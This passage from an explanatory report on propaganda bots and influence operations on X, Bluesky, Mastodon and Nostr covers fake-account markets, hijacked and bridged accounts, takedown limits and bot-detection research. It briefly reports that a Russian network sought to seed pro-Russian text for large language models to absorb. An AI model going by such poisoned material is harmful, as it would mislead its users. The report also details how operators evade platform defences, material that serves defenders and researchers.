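| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The last column matters for the formula. On Bluesky, more than half of the accounts had gone, but everything the researchers had bought remained. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts but left most of the engagement in place. A buyer who wanted a post to look popular had already got what they paid for, so a short account life would cost only the seller until it raised its prices.

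Sellers had more trouble filling orders in 2025 than in 2024. They delivered about 77% of an order within three days, down from about 96%. Engagement on X became more expensive to buy, except for views, which still sold at 156,000 for €10. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of it, and X had removed 2.5%.

The researchers easily registered four accounts by hand on Bluesky, the only open network in the test, but Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that their software created. Two months after the experiment began, it had also removed the four hand-made accounts. Even so, fake engagement cost less there than on any of the other six platforms.

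The experiment tested commercial sellers, and an operator with its own well-kept accounts might do better or worse. But commercial spam and political promotion overlap. The purchased accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material, though some also boosted political posts, including praise for China's armed forces on four platforms. If an influence operation rents accounts that spammers are already paying for, the two can share the cost.

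### Waiting costs almost nothing

A limit on new accounts makes an operator start earlier. Mastodon's default limit of five sign-ups per half hour lets one IP address open 240 accounts a day on one server, so an operator who stays far below that can still collect thousands within a year. If 5,000 accounts cost 10 cents each, buying them a year early ties up $500. Idle accounts give moderators little to notice, so T in the formula mostly starts when an account becomes active.

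The delay hurts spammers more than influence operations. A spam business earns nothing from idle accounts, and its 80,000 accounts would cost $8,000 up front, or 40 days of its income. An influence operation can order its accounts as soon as the election date is known. With 5,000 accounts each posting twice a day, it can publish a million posts in a hundred days.

*BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes an open AT Protocol server that Post-X Society, a Dutch group that investigates online influence campaigns, set up as a trap. In two months, 223 fake accounts registered there, with sign-ups rising from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November. The accounts posted nothing, but each followed about 36 others, often the same ones, to make them look popular. That is roughly 8,000 follows in total, fewer than Bluesky lets a single account make in one day. A limit on posting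 would not have affected these accounts, and neither would a limit of five sign-ups a second.

Networks can trust new accounts less than old ones, for instance by showing their posts to fewer people. That makes old accounts valuable, and people sell them. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that buying accounts with years of believable posts defeats checks on account age. It suggests looking for sudden changes instead, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. The paper doesn't test this idea, and a patient operator could make the change gradually.

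### Accounts that cost nothing

Some servers on open networks let anyone register, with few checks and perhaps nobody monitoring them. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) warned on 5 December that Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored network, had been registering accounts on open AT Protocol servers since November, after more than a year of similar activity on ActivityPub. IFTAS, which helps moderators on open networks, says the aim is to spread thousands of copies of the same post so that large language models take in pro-Russian material.

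When accounts are free, a in the formula is zero, so no limit per account can raise the operation's costs. But Portal Kombat, like a spammer, needs to send many posts, so Bluesky's limit for new servers could slow it down. That limit counts everything a server sends, however many accounts it has. The operation can get around the limit by using many small servers that belong to other people.

Operators can also take over real people's accounts. In April 2026, Bluesky users began to find propaganda on their own profiles. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* reports that the victims included journalists, professors, a pollster in Texas and an anime artist. One economist's account posted a fake news video that blamed a shortage of French police staff on France's support for Ukraine. He learned about it when a reporter contacted him.

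Researchers at Clemson University linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, European and British sanctions, and to an operation called Matryoshka that specialises in imitating news organisations. Darren Linvill of Clemson counted at least a couple of hundred hijacked accounts and thought the true number was much higher. According to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), Bluesky said nobody had broken into its systems. The attackers had probably used passwords leaked from elsewhere, and most of the accounts were old and dormant.

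A hijacked account gets past nearly every defence in this section. Its owner verified it, often years ago, and it has a real history and perhaps real followers. The attackers published at most a couple of thousand posts from hundreds of accounts, so rate limits didn't hinder them. The accounts weren't entirely free, since somebody had to obtain the passwords and log in, but the operator paid nothing for phone numbers or for building a reputation.

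Removal also becomes harder for the network, because the account has an innocent owner. Bluesky suspended some accounts until their owners came forward. It suspended a Baltimore political reporter's account while she was on holiday and told her little more than that somebody might have hacked it.

The campaign doesn't seem to have reached many people. Digital Today's *Bluesky blocks 8526 influence accounts over 1 year targeting state linked activity* reports that Bluesky acted within hours of the first posts. The posts averaged 50 views, so 2,000 of them would have drawn about 100,000. Linvill thinks a few posts that happened to spread widely would be enough to make the effort worthwhile for the operators. By late May 2026, Bluesky had removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed operations that year, more than the 3,619 it removed in all of 2025. Some of these were presumably hijacked accounts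 that went back to their owners.

Two-step verification, which requires a second code to log in, would stop most attackers who have only a leaked password. Bluesky offers and recommends it, but the owner of a dormant account is unlikely to see the recommendation.

### Paid badges

If phone numbers are too cheap to keep out propaganda, a network could charge its users. Twitter, now X, tried something close to this in late 2022, when it began selling its verified badge, at first for $8 a month. Until then, it had given the badge only to accounts it considered authentic and notable.

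At that price, badges for the 200 accounts in the earlier example would cost $1,600 a month, or about $53 a day, which is 1.2% of what the writers cost. The spammer's 80,000 badges would cost $640,000 a month. A compulsory badge would end most bulk spam. It would also hurt an operation that spreads its posts over 5,000 invented people, whose badges would cost about $1,300 a day, or 30% of what the writers cost. But $96 a year is far more than most honest users would pay, so a network that wants to keep them has to make the badge optional. An operator then buys it only for the few accounts that need to look important.

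Selling the badge also made it less informative. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* found that verified status was among the stronger differences between bots and people in data from before the badge was sold, at 1.27 standard deviations. The paper warns that a detector trained on current data shouldn't rely on the badge so heavily. The study had no recent labelled accounts, so it couldn't measure how much less informative the badge has become or how many bots now pay for it.

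Some spammers might recover part of the fee. X's payouts depend on engagement from paying subscribers, so a group of paid accounts could earn money by liking each other's posts.

Advertising is a better-documented test of whether a price keeps manipulators out. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake accounts that were ready to run ads on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up themselves on X. These accounts cost more than ordinary fake ones, and YouTube took the longest to approve the ads. But the campaigns ran on all five platforms, and €130 bought 206,234 views, about twice as many as the hijacked Bluesky accounts probably got.

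## Why takedowns are harder on open networks

Prices and limits do little to deter a sponsored operator, so networks mostly rely on finding and removing propaganda accounts. A removed account is cheap to replace, but its followers may have taken months to gather. How much the operator loses depends on who removes the account.

### What a removal does

| Who removes the account | Who stops seeing it | Where it can carry on |
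|---|---|---|
| X or Facebook | Everyone on that platform | On other platforms |
| The Mastodon server that hosts it | Everyone, as far as new posts go | Under a new account on another server, without its followers |
| Any other Mastodon server | That server's own users | On its home server and every server that hasn't blocked it |
| Bluesky's main service | Everyone who reads through Bluesky's app | On an independent data server, in other apps, or on Mastodon if a bridge copied it from there |
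| One Nostr relay | Readers whose apps get its posts only from that relay | On every other relay, with the same key and the same followers |

Even a central platform can remove accounts only from its own service. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. By early 2024, X had largely stopped sharing information about influence networks with other companies.

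On Mastodon, the same gap exists between servers. Suppose a fake account has 300 followers spread over 40 other servers. If the administrator of its home server suspends it, the operator has to start again elsewhere with no followers. If that administrator does nothing, the administrators of the other 40 servers each have to block the account, and its posts keep reaching any server that doesn't.

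Takedowns are harder still on Nostr, because users follow an author's key rather than an account on a server. In a hypothetical case, an operator publishes to five relays and a reader's app checks three of them. If each relay independently has an even chance of blocking the key, the reader stops seeing the account's posts only one time in eight.

Bluesky can hide an account from its own app, whichever server hosts it. By late November 2026 it had banned 167 of the 223 fake accounts on Post-X Society's trap server. But it can't delete anything from independent servers, which make up most of the thousands of data servers it counts on its network.

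### The campaign that crossed a bridge

In September 2025, around the time of Moldova's parliamentary election, researchers at CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates information manipulation, were following a hashtag about the country's president, Maia Sandu. Accounts with usernames ending in "ap.brid.gy" were spreading pro-Russian stories about her on Bluesky. The ending comes from Bridgy, a free service that copies posts between networks. When a Mastodon user follows Bridgy's account, Bridgy creates a matching account on Bluesky and copies the user's posts to it.

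*Roska Bridge* (Zoé D., 2026), CheckFirst's report on the campaign, traced these accounts back to Mastodon. The operators typically opened an account there, used it to publish and repost pro-Russian material, and connected it to the bridge after about ten days. The profiles seemed to come from a template that combined a job with some hobbies. One supposed archaeologist with an interest in amphibians and cooking had a photo that appeared to show a psychotherapist in Colorado.

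Most of the material came from Russian Telegram channels and from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites aimed at more than 90 countries. In one case, a Serbian Pravda site published an article, and seven minutes later the same picture and text appeared on Bluesky, with the text cut off mid-sentence. The Bluesky accounts never linked to Pravda, so a reader couldn't easily tell where a post came from. Some accounts posted up to 200 times in a day.

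In early May 2026, at least twelve accounts posted the same sentence blaming "Ukrainian #Nazis" for the 2014 fire in Odessa that killed more than 40 people. The accounts Zoé D. traced in this case were all on one Mastodon server, so its administrator could have stopped them. The wider campaign was spread over many servers, and losing one would hardly have affected the rest.

Accounts usually disappeared from Bluesky after a few weeks, and within two months at most, while the Mastodon originals often kept posting. One account missing from Bluesky was still copying Pravda articles to Mastodon about an hour after publication. Zoé D. assumes that Bluesky removed the missing accounts. Bluesky didn't answer CheckFirst's questions, but Bridgy's operators said that Bluesky takes down such accounts when it finds them. New groups of accounts arrived each month to replace the old ones.

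The campaign looks like the work of Portal Kombat, the operation behind the Pravda sites, though Zoé D. says there is no formal proof. But Bridgy's operators told CheckFirst that they had long known Portal Kombat was using their service.

The accounts had hardly any audience. After two weeks of heavy posting, two of them had no followers, and the others Zoé D. examined had few or none. This is partly circular because CheckFirst's software searched for accounts with fewer than ten followers and would have missed any that had become popular. Posts could also reach people who didn't follow the accounts, through busy hashtags such as #Hormuz. But the hundreds of accounts that matched the search drew no likes or comments from outsiders. The campaign is good evidence that propaganda can stay online on an open network, but much weaker evidence that anyone reads it there.

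When Bluesky removes an account that has no followers, the operator loses no audience and can replace it by bridging another Mastodon account, which is free to open. If the aim is to put pro-Russian text where AI companies will collect it, as IFTAS believes, a post on an unread Mastodon server may be almost as useful as a post on Bluesky.

### Servers that nobody looks after

IFTAS began tracking the campaign on 15 September 2025. Its report *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025), which it updated until April 2026, records how many accounts it had found.

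| Date | Accounts found | Average new accounts a day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | 571 | |
| 21 November 2025 | Over 750 | About 7 |
| 16 January 2026 | Over 1,400 | About 12 |
| 17 April 2026 | 2,500 | About 12 |

These are only the accounts IFTAS had found, so part of the growth may come from looking in more places. In January, IFTAS warned that there were probably others it didn't know about. In April, it said the number was growing faster than before, although average growth since January is about the same as in the two months before.

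By late May the accounts were spread over 180 Mastodon servers, according to IFTAS (2026). At twelve new accounts a day, each server would get one every fifteen days on average, so Mastodon's default limit on sign-ups would never affect them.

The operators also gave moderators little to object to at first. A new account often posted nothing for up to a week, sometimes longer, and then often wrote in the main language of its server. IFTAS found some better clues, such as a disposable email address at registration or an account whose first follow was the bridge. Some accounts posed as BBC News, Euronews or the Russian outlet Meduza.

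The accounts also followed one another, which spread copies of their posts to more servers. IFTAS complains that administrators, many of them volunteers, pay to handle hundreds of thousands of unwanted posts.

CheckFirst wrote to ten administrators whose servers hosted the accounts, and two replied. One said that approving every registration by hand had drastically reduced the activity of Russian bots, and that moderators dealt with reports within hours. Zoé D. still found about ten fake accounts on that server, created in January and inactive since February. The other, who also approved registrations by hand, had noticed that the operators would wait until one convincing account got through, then use Mastodon's invitation feature to bring in more accounts that didn't need approval.

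Many servers had nobody paying attention. IFTAS reports a spam account to its server and waits a week. If the account is still there, IFTAS messages the administrator, waits another week, tries email and waits a third week. A server that hasn't acted after at least 22 days becomes a candidate for IFTAS's list of abandoned and unmanaged servers, which other administrators can use to block it. In 22 days, an account posting 200 times a day could publish 4,400 posts.

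In May 2026, about 40% of the accounts IFTAS had reported, or roughly 1,000, were still online. The share had been the same some months earlier, when IFTAS answered a reader's comment. At that time, only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers where the accounts were concentrated. The problem may have been smaller than that figure suggests, because most Mastodon servers are small. If the few largest had all blocked the unmanaged servers, the accounts could not have reached most users. IFTAS doesn't say which servers had blocked them.

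An undated IFTAS post reports 2,343 accounts that no server had acted on, far more than 40% of 2,500. Either the post was written later, when the campaign was much larger, or the servers removed most of the accounts shortly before the end of May.

Operators can set up their own servers, so they don't have to rely on other people's neglect. In an undated discussion among administrators, Ryabitsev-Prime predicted that spammers would eventually send posts from hacked websites, making blocklists ineffective. One participant objected that Mastodon servers reject posts without a valid signature, but another answered that a hacked site with its own domain name could run compatible software and sign the posts itself. Each hacked site would then count as a new server that every administrator would have to block.

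### Two people running a bridge

All the copied posts had to pass through Bridgy, so it was the one place where somebody could have cut the campaign off from Bluesky. Bridgy's operators answered CheckFirst within three hours, saying that they carry over users' and servers' existing blocks and blocklists and apply some general blocklists of their own. But the two operators work part-time, have "no deep expertise" in misinformation, and don't host the original accounts. They depend on other people to tell them which accounts are fake.

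IFTAS shut most of its services in 2025 because it couldn't find funding, according to Fediverse Report, a newsletter about open social networks. In January 2026 it stopped reporting the propaganda accounts one by one because this took too much time, but by May it was again reporting each one it found. A campaign that needs about a dozen new accounts a day kept several volunteer groups busy for months.

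Closing the bridge wouldn't have solved the problem for good, because Bridgy's code is public and an operator could run a private copy. Portal Kombat also no longer needed a bridge after it moved to independent AT Protocol servers in November 2026. IFTAS tells administrators of these servers to expect a handful of accounts a day, too few to trigger a rate limit. It suggests requiring invitations, or closing registration if nobody is monitoring the server. Bluesky can still hide these accounts from its own users, as it did with most of those on the Dutch trap server, but only the server's owner can delete them.

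### Bluesky's removals

Bluesky removed 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations in 2025, fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 2.08 million accounts it removed that year. Bluesky thinks it removed more propaganda accounts than that, because its ordinary spam systems probably caught some without identifying them as such. By late May 2026 it had removed another 4,907 that year, about 33 a day, compared with 10 a day in 2025.

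The increase may reflect better detection rather than more propaganda, because Bluesky was still building its capacity to find influence operations during 2025, when it hired an analyst for the purpose. Bluesky also doesn't publish an estimate of how many accounts it misses, so it's impossible to tell from the number of removals how well the defence works.

Arab News quotes Bluesky's safety team as saying that the operators behind the hijacked accounts of spring 2026 had used the tactic elsewhere for years, but that this was the first time the team had seen them try it on Bluesky. The team's figure of 50 views per post and Digital Today's report that Bluesky acted within hours cover only that campaign, not all 4,907 accounts. Quick removals kept the audience small but did not persuade the operators to stop, since The Star reports that the hijackings continued in waves from April until at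 least late May.

Bluesky was apparently much slower with the bridged accounts, which lasted for weeks. One likely reason is that people notice when a journalist they follow suddenly posts a fake news video, while an account without followers draws no complaints. Bluesky also says bridges make it harder to detect an operation and identify who is behind it, although Bluesky can remove the copies from its own network.

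Most Bluesky users still read through the company's own app, so Bluesky's record is good evidence about a network with open rules and one dominant company, but not about Mastodon or Nostr. If more people switched to other apps, each app would need its own moderators or would have to rely on Bluesky's.

### Stolen names

Fake accounts are harder to recognise when they use a real person's name. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a Clemson University study, describes a network that did this on Bluesky in January and February 2025. The network belonged to Matryoshka, the Russian operation that later hijacked real accounts there. It impersonated moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, and promoted right-wing German politics in the weeks before Germany's federal election.

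The operators could take these names because Bluesky was fairly new, and many people with a following on Twitter hadn't yet opened an account there. The impersonation is also harder to discover, since a professor who has never used Bluesky won't come across an impostor there or report one. Fecher and colleagues had help from Antibot4Navalny, a Russian volunteer group that has tracked bots since 2018, and from another group called dTeam.

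Impersonation was already common on Bluesky. Indicator's *44 of the top 100 bluesky accounts have a duplicate* examined 305 popular accounts of named people in late 2024 and found that at least 74 had a double. Only 16% of the doubles it reviewed carried a label warning of impersonation. Most seemed to be low-effort attempts to attract attention, with no sign of a political sponsor. The median double had 90 followers, which at the time put it in the top 5% of Bluesky accounts. This suggests that impersonating a real person attracts more followers than inventing one.

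Bluesky users can prove who they are by using their own website's address as a username, which more than 309,000 accounts do. In 2025 Bluesky also began to award verification badges, and 4,327 of its 41 million accounts had one by the end of the year. Neither measure protects people who haven't joined from impersonation. Readers can also learn little from a missing badge, because nearly every account lacks one.

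### Who can look for propaganda

Propaganda is harder to remove from open networks but often easier to find there. Because Bluesky's data is public, CheckFirst could write software to search for new accounts with the bridge's ending in their usernames, no banner picture and hardly any followers. It sometimes found them before they started posting. The operators used the bridge to reach more readers, but IFTAS found that the campaign's repeated usernames and posting times stood out more clearly on Bluesky than across Mastodon's separate servers.

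Outsiders have caught other operations this way. Alliance4Europe's *Sky's the Limit* (2025) describes more than 100 German-language accounts that became active on Bluesky on 17 January 2025. They belonged to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, and replied to real users' posts with attacks on Ukraine and the German government. Together with accounts in other languages, they published over 4,900 posts in a week and got almost no response. Alliance4Europe published its findings ten days after the accounts became active.

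Mastodon is less transparent because each server decides what to show. Zoé D. couldn't measure the campaign's full extent there, partly because some of the servers hosting the accounts blocked outside access.

Twitter used to give researchers a good deal of data. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it released posts from six networks in China and Iran that had targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta and her colleagues used them to show that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. In March 2023, Prospect reports, Twitter announced that research access to its data would start at $42,000 a month. That is about half a million dollars a year, nearly as much as Rybar hoped to charge for its most ambitious campaign in Africa.

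In 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which around 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. It released few other details. DiResta points out that nobody outside X can tell what the rest of the accounts did, or whether the 200 were a separate campaign or a small part of a spam business. Politicians still began to talk as if 200,000 Chinese accounts had manufactured American opposition to data centres. Darren Linvill of Clemson reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

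Without data, false alarms and premature celebrations are also hard to refute. In October 2026 many people, including Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, credited Ukrainian drone strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, with silencing large numbers of Russian bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the story was based on a real chart showing a steep fall in automated internet traffic, but that much of the supposed confirmation came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant.

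Besides public posts, a platform can see its users' internet addresses, devices and login times, which often provide the best evidence that one operator controls many accounts. Outsiders can't see that data, so they have to judge by behaviour. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, picked out suspected pro-Iranian accounts on Bluesky by signs such as constant reposting, little engagement and links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged. An American who opposes the war and spends all day online could show several of the same signs.

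A wrong guess matters less while outsiders only publish lists, because someone with more information can still check them. IFTAS checks each account on its public list every six hours to see whether the account's server has removed it or reported it as a false positive. On Mastodon, the administrator of an account's home server has the login records, but eight out of ten administrators CheckFirst contacted never replied.

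## How propaganda bots are used in public discussion

Many estimates of how many bots take part in a debate rely on scores from Botometer and similar tools. Errors in these scores affect which accounts researchers study.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

Developers train bot-scoring tools on thousands of accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026), these tools use an account's posting frequency, its profile text, its ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the words, hashtags and links it posts. They learn which combinations of these features are typical of the labelled bots and score other accounts by how closely they match.

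The bot detector Botometer works best on familiar kinds of bot. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of the research, describes an independent test in which Botometer was over 90% accurate on most collections of bots. But it recognised only 2.75% of one type, bursty bots, and fewer than 10% of the bots in another collection. A later version used a better choice of training accounts to try to fix this.

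False alarms can greatly inflate estimates of the number of bots. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 accounts in a debate are bots, and a tool catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It flags 900 bots and 4,950 people, so about 85% of the flagged accounts are human. If the debate had no bots at all, the tool would still flag 5,000 accounts, and researchers who relied on it would conclude that 5% of the participants were bots.

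Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots, a common name for propaganda bots, and found no bots among them. They conclude that studies of this kind have only investigated the mistakes of Botometer, a bot-detection tool. That may go too far, since a careful operator's accounts could also fool a person checking them by hand. But estimates of the share of bots in a debate deserve little trust if they rest on Botometer scores alone.

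Ariyarathne and colleagues tried a different signal, how much an account's behaviour changes over time. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, with dots for long pauses. They then cut the string into short segments and measured how much each one differed from everything before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human accounts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Some collections of bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because somebody had repurposed old accounts. This gives some support to the idea of detecting bought accounts by sudden changes in their behaviour.

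### Looking for accounts that act together

Even a perfect bot detector would miss an operation staffed by people, such as the Venezuelans who post for activity awards. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that accounts from some influence campaigns differed little from ordinary ones, and they note that detection is hardest when a campaign employs real people. Many researchers therefore compare accounts with one another instead of judging each one alone.

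In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) connect two accounts if both use the same hashtags, share the same links, repost the same posts or the same people, or post at the same times. Because unrelated accounts often share popular hashtags, the researchers shuffle the data a thousand times to estimate how much overlap chance would produce, and drop any connection that chance could easily explain. An account's score is the largest number of these signals that connect it to any one other account.

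The method was tested on 26 campaigns that Twitter had removed, each with a set of ordinary accounts for comparison. The usual measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen propaganda account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The median across campaigns was 0.56. Adding the app each account used to post as a signal raised it to 0.64.

The improvement is real, but the detector is still weak. A platform that used it to suspend accounts automatically would wrongly suspend a great many ordinary accounts. In ten of the 26 campaigns, the propaganda accounts didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary ones even with the extra signal.

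### Tools that several campaigns shared

Every tweet used to carry the name of the app that posted it. Pote and colleagues used these names to study 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They excluded the official Twitter apps and other widely used ones, which left 496 apps that about 8,600 accounts had used to post 21 million tweets.

The largest group was 48 apps whose names began with "erased", followed by a number. They appeared in twelve campaigns, including ones from Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Serbia, and 1,453 accounts used them. One app appeared in campaigns from ten countries. The apps posted almost only original tweets. Pote and colleagues think the apps probably belonged to a service that rented out automated posting to anyone who paid, but can't confirm this because the apps no longer exist.

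The matching names are weaker evidence than they look, because "erased" might be a label that Twitter gave to deleted apps. One app serving ten countries' campaigns is stronger evidence, although an ordinary posting tool open to anyone might also have served them all. Other campaigns certainly used commercial products. Russian and Venezuelan accounts both used Twibble, which automatically tweets a website's new articles, and there is no sign that the two operations were connected.

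Shared tools make influence operations cheaper to start because operators don't have to write any software. Operators can get around a platform's rate limits by spreading their posts over several apps. Permissions an account has granted to an app can remain active after the platform suspends the account.

Some operators built their own tools. Two sets of accounts run by the Internet Research Agency posted through apps called "masss post4" and "masss post5". Both sets spread the same invented story about a disaster at a chemical plant, but the sets had no accounts in common, which suggests the Agency had separated them so that Twitter wouldn't find both at once.

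Researchers can no longer repeat this analysis on new campaigns, because X has stopped including the app's name in the data it provides.

### Boosting posts and hashtags

The simplest use of a propaganda bot is reposting. In one Russian network, Pote and colleagues found 851 accounts that posted through seven apps, and 96% of their posts were reposts. Activity on the different apps tended to rise and fall on the same days, as one would expect if a single operator ran them all.

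Boosting doesn't always need fake accounts. The researchers came across 33 apps for a family of web games called RoundYearFun, whose players had complained that the games posted and followed people in their name. When the researchers connected a test account to one of the games, it promptly followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four cryptocurrency posts without notifying them. This looks like commercial promotion, but a political sponsor could use the same method, and it would get past phone verification because the accounts belong to real people.

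Boosting a post does not necessarily win it more readers. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied how users on X can repeatedly undo a repost and repost the same post, which puts it back in front of their followers each time. The study covered posts that X had labelled as Japanese and that drew at least 1,000 reactions between April 2025 and March 2026. In almost 900,000 cases, at least one account had reposted the same post three times or more. The highest count was 4,437 repeats by one account.

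They then matched posts that received early repeats with similar posts that didn't, and counted how many different accounts had reacted to each after a week. Posts with more repeats did not get reactions from more accounts. The result depended on the repeating account's usual audience size. When that audience was small, the repeated posts got reactions from a little over 40% as many accounts as the matched posts. The difference nearly disappeared when an account with the same usual audience size had reposted the matched post just once.

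This doesn't prove that repeating is useless, because people may choose to repeat posts that are already failing, and the researchers couldn't find a suitable match for most of the repeated posts. But the results fit the explanation that an account can only show a post to its existing audience, however often it reposts it. Repeats do raise the number of reactions, so a boosted post looks more popular than it is.

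Most of the organised repeating was spam. The 9.5% of posts that attracted several accounts that habitually repeat posts received 83% of all repeats. Of those repeats, 98% went to posts written only in Chinese characters, mostly advertising, and 0.42% went to posts containing political words. When political posts were repeated, 81% of the time a single account did it, typically three to nine times. Many of those accounts may belong to keen supporters of a party. Toya and colleagues warn that their data, which excludes posts with fewer than 1,000 reactions, can't rule out political manipulation by other means.

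### Replying to prominent people

A propaganda bot without followers can reach an audience the way spam bots do, by replying to popular posts. Pote and colleagues cite earlier research on groups of accounts that coordinated their replies to influential people, sometimes to support them and sometimes to harass them. Doppelgänger's replies on Bluesky have been measured, and they got almost no response.

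However, a lack of response is a poor measure of harassment, because a journalist may read two hundred insults in her replies even if no one else does.

### Drowning out a topic

In December 2011, protesters in Moscow disputed the results of Russia's parliamentary election, and many people followed events through Twitter hashtags, including one named after Triumfalnaya Square, where the protests began. Over two days, thousands of bots filled twenty of these hashtags with gibberish and jeers. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (Thomas, Grier and Paxson, 2012) reconstructed the attack from Twitter's own records, including email addresses and login data that outsiders don't normally see.

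| 5–6 December 2011 | Bots | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 25,860 | 20,986 |
| Tweets | 440,793 | 876,774 |
| Tweets per account | About 17 | About 42 |
| Logins from Russia | 1% | 56% |

The accounts almost certainly came from the spam market. Nearly all had addresses from the Russian email provider mail.ru, and their names followed four patterns. The researchers found about 975,000 accounts with the same patterns among those registered through mail.ru in the previous year, and 80% of them had no friends, followers or tweets. Apparently a seller had created the accounts in bulk and the attackers had bought about 3% of them. Nobody has established who the attackers were.

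The attackers had prepared for months. Some of the bots first tweeted in May 2011, when 4,215 of them posted tweets mocking a well-known anti-corruption blogger, though they had no real followers to read them. The median bot had 122 followers, most of them other bots in the attack.

Charging for messages or limiting them should hinder a flood like this more than any other use of propaganda bots, because a flood needs many messages to arrive while people are looking. But the average bot tweeted less than half as often as the average real user, so any limit on posts per account would have affected the protesters first. A charge of a tenth of a cent per tweet would have cost the attackers about $440.

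Proof-of-work would have made the attack harder but probably would not have stopped it. The attack peaked at 1,846 tweets a minute. If each tweet had required a 43-second puzzle, the attackers would have needed about 1,300 computers running at once. On the second day they logged in from 11,356 internet addresses, many of which probably belonged to hijacked computers. About 39% of the bots' addresses were on a blocklist for spam and malicious software, compared with 21% of real users' addresses, so the blocklist alone is only modest evidence of hijacking.

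Ranking search results by relevance helped more. Twitter's search could show either the newest tweets or the ones it ranked as most relevant, based partly on their popularity and the searcher's own connections. Relevance searches returned 53% fewer bot tweets than searches for the newest tweets, and 64% fewer among the top five results. Relevance was the default, so most people got this protection automatically. Flooding a network with messages works best where apps sort posts by time, as many Mastodon and Nostr apps do.

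Twitter had suspended 24,203 of the bots by the time of the analysis, but only a fifth of the seller's whole stock. Anyone could buy the remaining hundreds of thousands of accounts for another attack. Verkamp and Gupta's *Five Incidents, One Theme* examines five political events in 2011 and 2012 in which similar attacks drowned out protest with Twitter spam.

### Posing as local citizens or news outlets

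Among the Russian accounts that Pote and colleagues examined, a group of twelve only reposted. They shared articles from the *Guardian*, *Time* and other real publications, mixed with posts from supposed local papers such as TodayPittsburgh, ChicagoILDaily and PhoenixNewsAZ, which Twitter has since suspended. The twelve accounts reposted through five apps, and the four apps active in the same period were busiest at exactly the same hours.

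Fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens need to post about more than politics to be convincing. In Ecuador, 260 accounts combined a campaign against a mayor with posts about Real Madrid and special offers in shops. They all posted through the same commercial tool, which exposed them because about one in six pairs of accounts had nearly identical patterns of daily activity. A set of 79 accounts in an operation from the United Arab Emirates was less convincing because each account posted in almost nine languages on average.

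Some operators disguised their software too. Over a thousand accounts in a Saudi operation posted through apps with names such as "Twitter for I phone 0", so that at a glance their tweets would seem to come from an ordinary phone. Another app imitated Tweetbot, a popular Twitter program, but replaced one letter of "iOS" with a Greek capital that looks the same. Other accounts from Saudi Arabia and Egypt automatically posted religious texts. Researchers at Stanford had earlier described this practice, in the Saudi case, as a cover for political messages.

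### Faking agreement

Propaganda bots can also make an opinion look common by having many accounts repeat it. Re: Russia's *Bots On Russian Social Media* reports that 120,000 bots wrote about 7.3 million comments on VKontakte in 2023. The figures come from Botnadzor, a project that tracks bots there, and include accounts that aren't fully automated. They could be too high or too low, depending on how well Botnadzor recognises bots.

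The accounts averaged 61 comments each over the year, or one every six days. Anyone who looked at only one account would see somebody who comments now and then. At a tenth of a cent per comment, all the comments that year would have cost $7,300.

The spiral of silence theory explains why such comments might matter even if they persuade nobody. People dislike being isolated, so they speak up when those around them seem to agree and keep quiet when they don't. Their silence makes the other side look stronger, which silences more people. Eventually one opinion may appear to have won, although most people privately reject it. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory and notes that what people see online affects their sense of what others think, but only slightly.

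### How few bots might be enough

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer simulation of this theory. Each simulated person holds one of two opinions on a controversial question and decides whether to express it based on what their neighbours in the network express. A few people have far more connections than the rest, as on real social networks. The researchers then added bots. In a highly polarised debate, bots making up 2 to 4% of participants could be enough to change which opinion seemed dominant in two cases out of three, depending on their position in the network and how densely connected it was.

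The percentage refers to the people in one conversation, not a whole platform. In a debate among 5,000 people, it would mean 100 to 200 bots, which cost almost nothing to buy. But the result assumes that people behave as the spiral of silence predicts, and it applies only to what they say in public, not what they think. It also depends on bots being connected to real people. In the 2011 attack, bots made up 55% of the accounts in the conversation, but most of their connections were to each other.

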